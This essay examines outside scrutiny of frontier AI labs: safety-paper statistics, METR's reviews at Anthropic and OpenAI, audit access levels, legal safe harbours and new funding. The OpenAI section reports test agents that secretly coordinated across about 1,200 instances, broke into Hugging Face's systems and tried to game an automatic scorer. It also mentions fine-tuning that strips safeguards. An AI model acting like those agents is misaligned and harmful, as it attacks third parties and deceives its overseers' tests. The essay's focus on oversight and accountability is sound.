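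## Whether outsiders can still check the companies

SB 53 protects some people who report a danger, but someone has to find the danger first. Checking a frontier AI company from outside takes skilled people, access to its models or records, money for staff and computing, and enough legal protection that the company can't easily ban or sue the testers. When a researcher moves from a university to a company, outsiders mainly lose skill. They can still test publicly available models, but they need the company's permission to test unreleased ones, however much funding they have.

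### More safety papers than ever

A dataset released in July 2026 is the best evidence that safety research outside the labs isn't shrinking. It covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) had accepted since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities, placing 2,328 in the safety group.

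| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, as the conferences grew 4.4-fold and safety's share of their papers grew 25-fold. The increase looks dramatic because the number started at nine, but it also rose tenfold between 2023 and 2026.

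Most of the growth came from people outside the known safety organisations. The compilers searched the full papers for names from a list of such organisations, fellowships and funders. They found a link to at least one in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, accounting for about 85% of the increase. The academics whom McAleese's headcount missed probably wrote many of them. The compilers estimate that they overlooked about a tenth of the links, which would hardly change the result.

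Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together, these make up at most 10% of the total, because some papers may be counted more than once. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so its staff seem to help often with projects led by others.

These numbers measure how much safety research gets into conferences, not how closely anyone is checking the companies. They include a student's paper on a better way to train an open-weight model, but leave out a report that an outside team publishes on its own website after months inside a lab. Only 55 of the papers are about testing for dangerous capabilities, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Another 286 are about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but many of those could be about open-weight models or new methods of attack.

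Some of the growth may also come from researchers describing familiar work as safety work, since the language model was given only titles and abstracts. Nobody seems to have made a more useful count, which would record, for each safety claim in the companies' system cards, whether anyone outside the companies had tested it, how soon, and with what result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside check of a lab in 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and that they held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

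METR found that Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but it said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

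An outsider could have attempted the same calculation with public models, but with less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump rather than a general change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to believe. METR also saw figures on training compute and the company's forecasts for a future model.

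Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic starting from one of the company's blog posts, and some colleagues disagreed with the modelling. The difficulty is that faster coding doesn't translate directly into faster research. If researchers spend half their time on code and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, then making the code $s$ times faster raises their overall speed by a factor of

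$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s},$$

which can never exceed 2. If people can replace some of the slow work with more code, the limit is higher. An outsider has to guess which description is closer, while someone inside can at least ask the researchers.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly passed 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", but no university could have corrected the wording without seeing the private report.

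METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about overall risk. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so the two disagreed more about the speed of research than about the immediate danger.

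Readers can't check most of this for themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when the company removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

The House of Commons business committee asked for the full version of METR's report in November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) argued on the company's behalf that the material could help other AI developers go faster, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Commercial secrecy is a good reason not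 to publish something, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it private. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should also request the report, using a subpoena.

Gyges doubts that METR could be a real check on Anthropic even with full access, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. METR's criticisms show that it was willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but not what would happen if it recommended stopping a release.

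### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which hired Greenblatt from another non-profit, Redwood Research, as a contractor.

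The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software using a particular flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

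The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began on the evening of 29 July, the day they agreed terms. A professor whose university has to approve the contract first would struggle to start that quickly. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

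On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the team noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had sent each one. From this they judged that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

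By then they had more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. The copies made errors that the team sometimes took a while to catch, and they tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They used about $400,000 of free credits, which is two thirds of the maximum the NSF has offered a small AI safety project over three years. OpenAI also raised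 the limit on how fast they could use the model to ten times its original level.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed them to quote only thirty pieces of the agents' raw reasoning.

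OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, and had also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and did not vouch for it. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some things still stayed secret.

### What universities can check with ordinary access

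University researchers can check a company's claim without its help if the claim is about a product they can use or a number they can recalculate. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for new lawyers in the United States. Eric Martínez of MIT checked this using exam statistics, with no special access to GPT-4. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) found that the comparison seemed to use people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Compared with the July test takers, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays.

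Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from universities, tested an OpenAI safeguard in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* OpenAI had begun to let customers train GPT-3.5 Turbo further on their own examples, and said that it screened those examples to preserve the model's safety features. The researchers used the same paid service as any other customer, and removed much of the protection by training the model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They couldn't find out whether real customers had done the same, because only OpenAI had the records.

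A more recent University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), is about health advice rather than AI safety in the narrow sense. It gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. The three models tested identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Developers often report how well their models answer medical exam questions, and those scores could mislead a patient even if they were all accurate. METR could not have learned how well the public uses these models by reading Anthropic's files, and a university is well equipped to run a trial with over a thousand people.

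Trials like this are slow, though. By the time a journal published the Oxford results, OpenAI had replaced the model in the study several times. Such trials can still show that a type of claim is unreliable, but their results come too late to help a company decide whether to release its next model.

### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguished four kinds of access to a model and argued that sending it questions isn't enough to audit it. The authors included several heads of university safety groups, such as David Krueger, David Bau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

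| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions | Finding failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers as well, such as the probability of each next word | A faster search for failures |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Looking for the cause of a failure, or for abilities that safety training has hidden |
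| Outside-the-box | Records of how the company trained, tested and used the model | Knowing where to look, and whether the company's account is complete |

A tester who only asks questions can prove that a failure exists, but has trouble showing that one is rare. Suppose the tester tries $n$ random requests and sees no failures. The highest failure rate $p$ that still fits this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

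$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. If users sent a million similar requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures daily. People who want a model to misbehave also choose their requests deliberately. A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to a request make a bad answer more likely, and can find failures in an hour that random questions might never reveal.

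Companies worry that testers could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues replied that testers could work through a restricted connection or at the company's offices, so the weights don't have to leave the building. Testers could also sign the kind of contract that financial auditors already sign.

Some of this has since happened. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and was talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed the following month to let four organisations work inside the company. But METR's two investigations relied mainly on records and interviews, which are in the last row of the table. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

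The companies also choose whom to admit, and the partners that Anthropic named don't include a university group. Universities might find the terms hard to accept, because METR's access is conditional on the company's right to redact, and many American universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication, since their students need to publish. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Universities might be better suited to designing such tests than to placing researchers in a San Francisco office for eleven weeks.

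A company that has let outsiders test its models can later refuse, even when the tester is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with about 50 safety researchers, good relations with the labs and no shares in them. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. On 3 December, the British government told Parliament that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to a written question and answer, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026). Both can be true if the institute tests most leading models but not all.

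More access wouldn't solve everything. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety. An accountant can check a company's profits because there are settled rules for calculating them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to prove wrong. At present, a handful of evaluators see the evidence and everyone else has to rely on their judgement. Cotra would like companies to share the evidence more widely, so that many people can argue about what it means.

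### Legal protection for testers

Companies' terms often forbid the most useful tests that outsiders with ordinary accounts can do, such as getting round a safeguard. A company can close a tester's account for this, and in the United States the tester may also have to worry about laws against computer fraud and bypassing digital locks.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let a trusted third party, such as a university, decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an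 open letter supporting the proposal.

Lawsuits against AI safety researchers have been rare, which is one objection to the proposal to protect outside testers. But even a rare lawsuit can discourage people, especially a doctoral student without a lawyer, and a suspended account can end a project within minutes. Another objection is that protected testers might publish ways to misuse a model. The proposal therefore requires them to report flaws to the company first, though this gives the company some control over when the flaws are published.

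The main change since then is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which asks companies with the riskiest models to give some independent evaluators free access. It also asks them not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. In the United States, the Librarian of Congress declined in October 2024 to exempt research on generative AI from the law on digital locks, largely because the obstacles to that research seemed to come from the companies' own terms.

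In 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues extracted the hidden reasoning of models from three companies. These protections are meant for that sort of work, which a more cautious student might have decided not to do.

### What could replace the lost capacity

Outsiders checking a released product are usually most short of people's time. For an unreleased product, they are most short of access, but Wijk and colleagues' experience suggests that the main shortage could quickly become people. After OpenAI gave them the transcripts, they didn't have enough experts to read them. A law that opened every lab to outsiders tomorrow would probably cause the same shortage on a larger scale, and the labs have been hiring the people who could fill it.

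Some researchers later leave the companies for outside organisations. Joe Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, and Tom Cunningham went there from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who have worked at a company know where it keeps its records and which questions will embarrass it, which is hard to learn at a university. But these three went to a non-profit or a government body, where they can check companies but don't train doctoral students.

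Researchers also move from evaluators to AI companies, as they do from universities. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, then at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a well-known paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had hired and then fired both of them. An institute that trains good testers may therefore lose them to the companies it tests.

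Public computing would ease outside researchers' shortage of money more than their shortage of people. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips for researchers to share. A university group could use such a machine to test attacks on open-weight models or repeat a company's published experiment on a larger scale. It still couldn't run Claude or GPT there unless Anthropic or OpenAI supplied the weights. Governments could offer a public cluster as a secure place to run these models, but no company seems to have agreed to such an arrangement.

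Canada and Germany are putting much larger sums into LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montreal. Their commitments were vague in February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work only as a possible area of cooperation. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada had also signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". By October, Bengio was writing that the two countries had committed more than $200 million.

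LawZero had about 30 employees in February and wanted more than 200. The other 170 would outnumber the 125 full-time equivalents McAleese found in all university safety groups, although some of the new hires would be engineers or administrators from outside the field. If each employee cost $400,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, $200 million would pay for 200 employees for two and a half years. LawZero's main purpose is to build a safer kind of AI, so most of this money won't pay for checking what Anthropic or OpenAI has done. LawZero's hiring could even reduce the number of people available to do that checking.

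Illinois is creating demand for outside checks by requiring them. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't cancel a legally required audit as easily as it can withdraw an invitation to outside researchers. The audits' usefulness will depend on whether auditors test models themselves or mainly confirm that the company followed its own procedures, much of which accountants and consultants could do.

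The first job needs specialists. If a serious audit took ten of them three months, and the law covered eight companies, annual audits would require the full-time work of 20 people, or two fifths of the UK institute's staff in McAleese's count. METR would be an obvious candidate to do them, but it is already busy. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is also working with the UK institute, giving technical help to the European AI Office and taking part in an American government consortium. When it needed a third investigator for the Hugging Face incident, it borrowed one from Redwood.

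Universities could add to this small group, since a professor who stays can train new evaluators every year. But a student who began a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, two years after the first Illinois audits are due. Until then, the auditors will have to come from fellowships, related fields such as computer security, or the labs.
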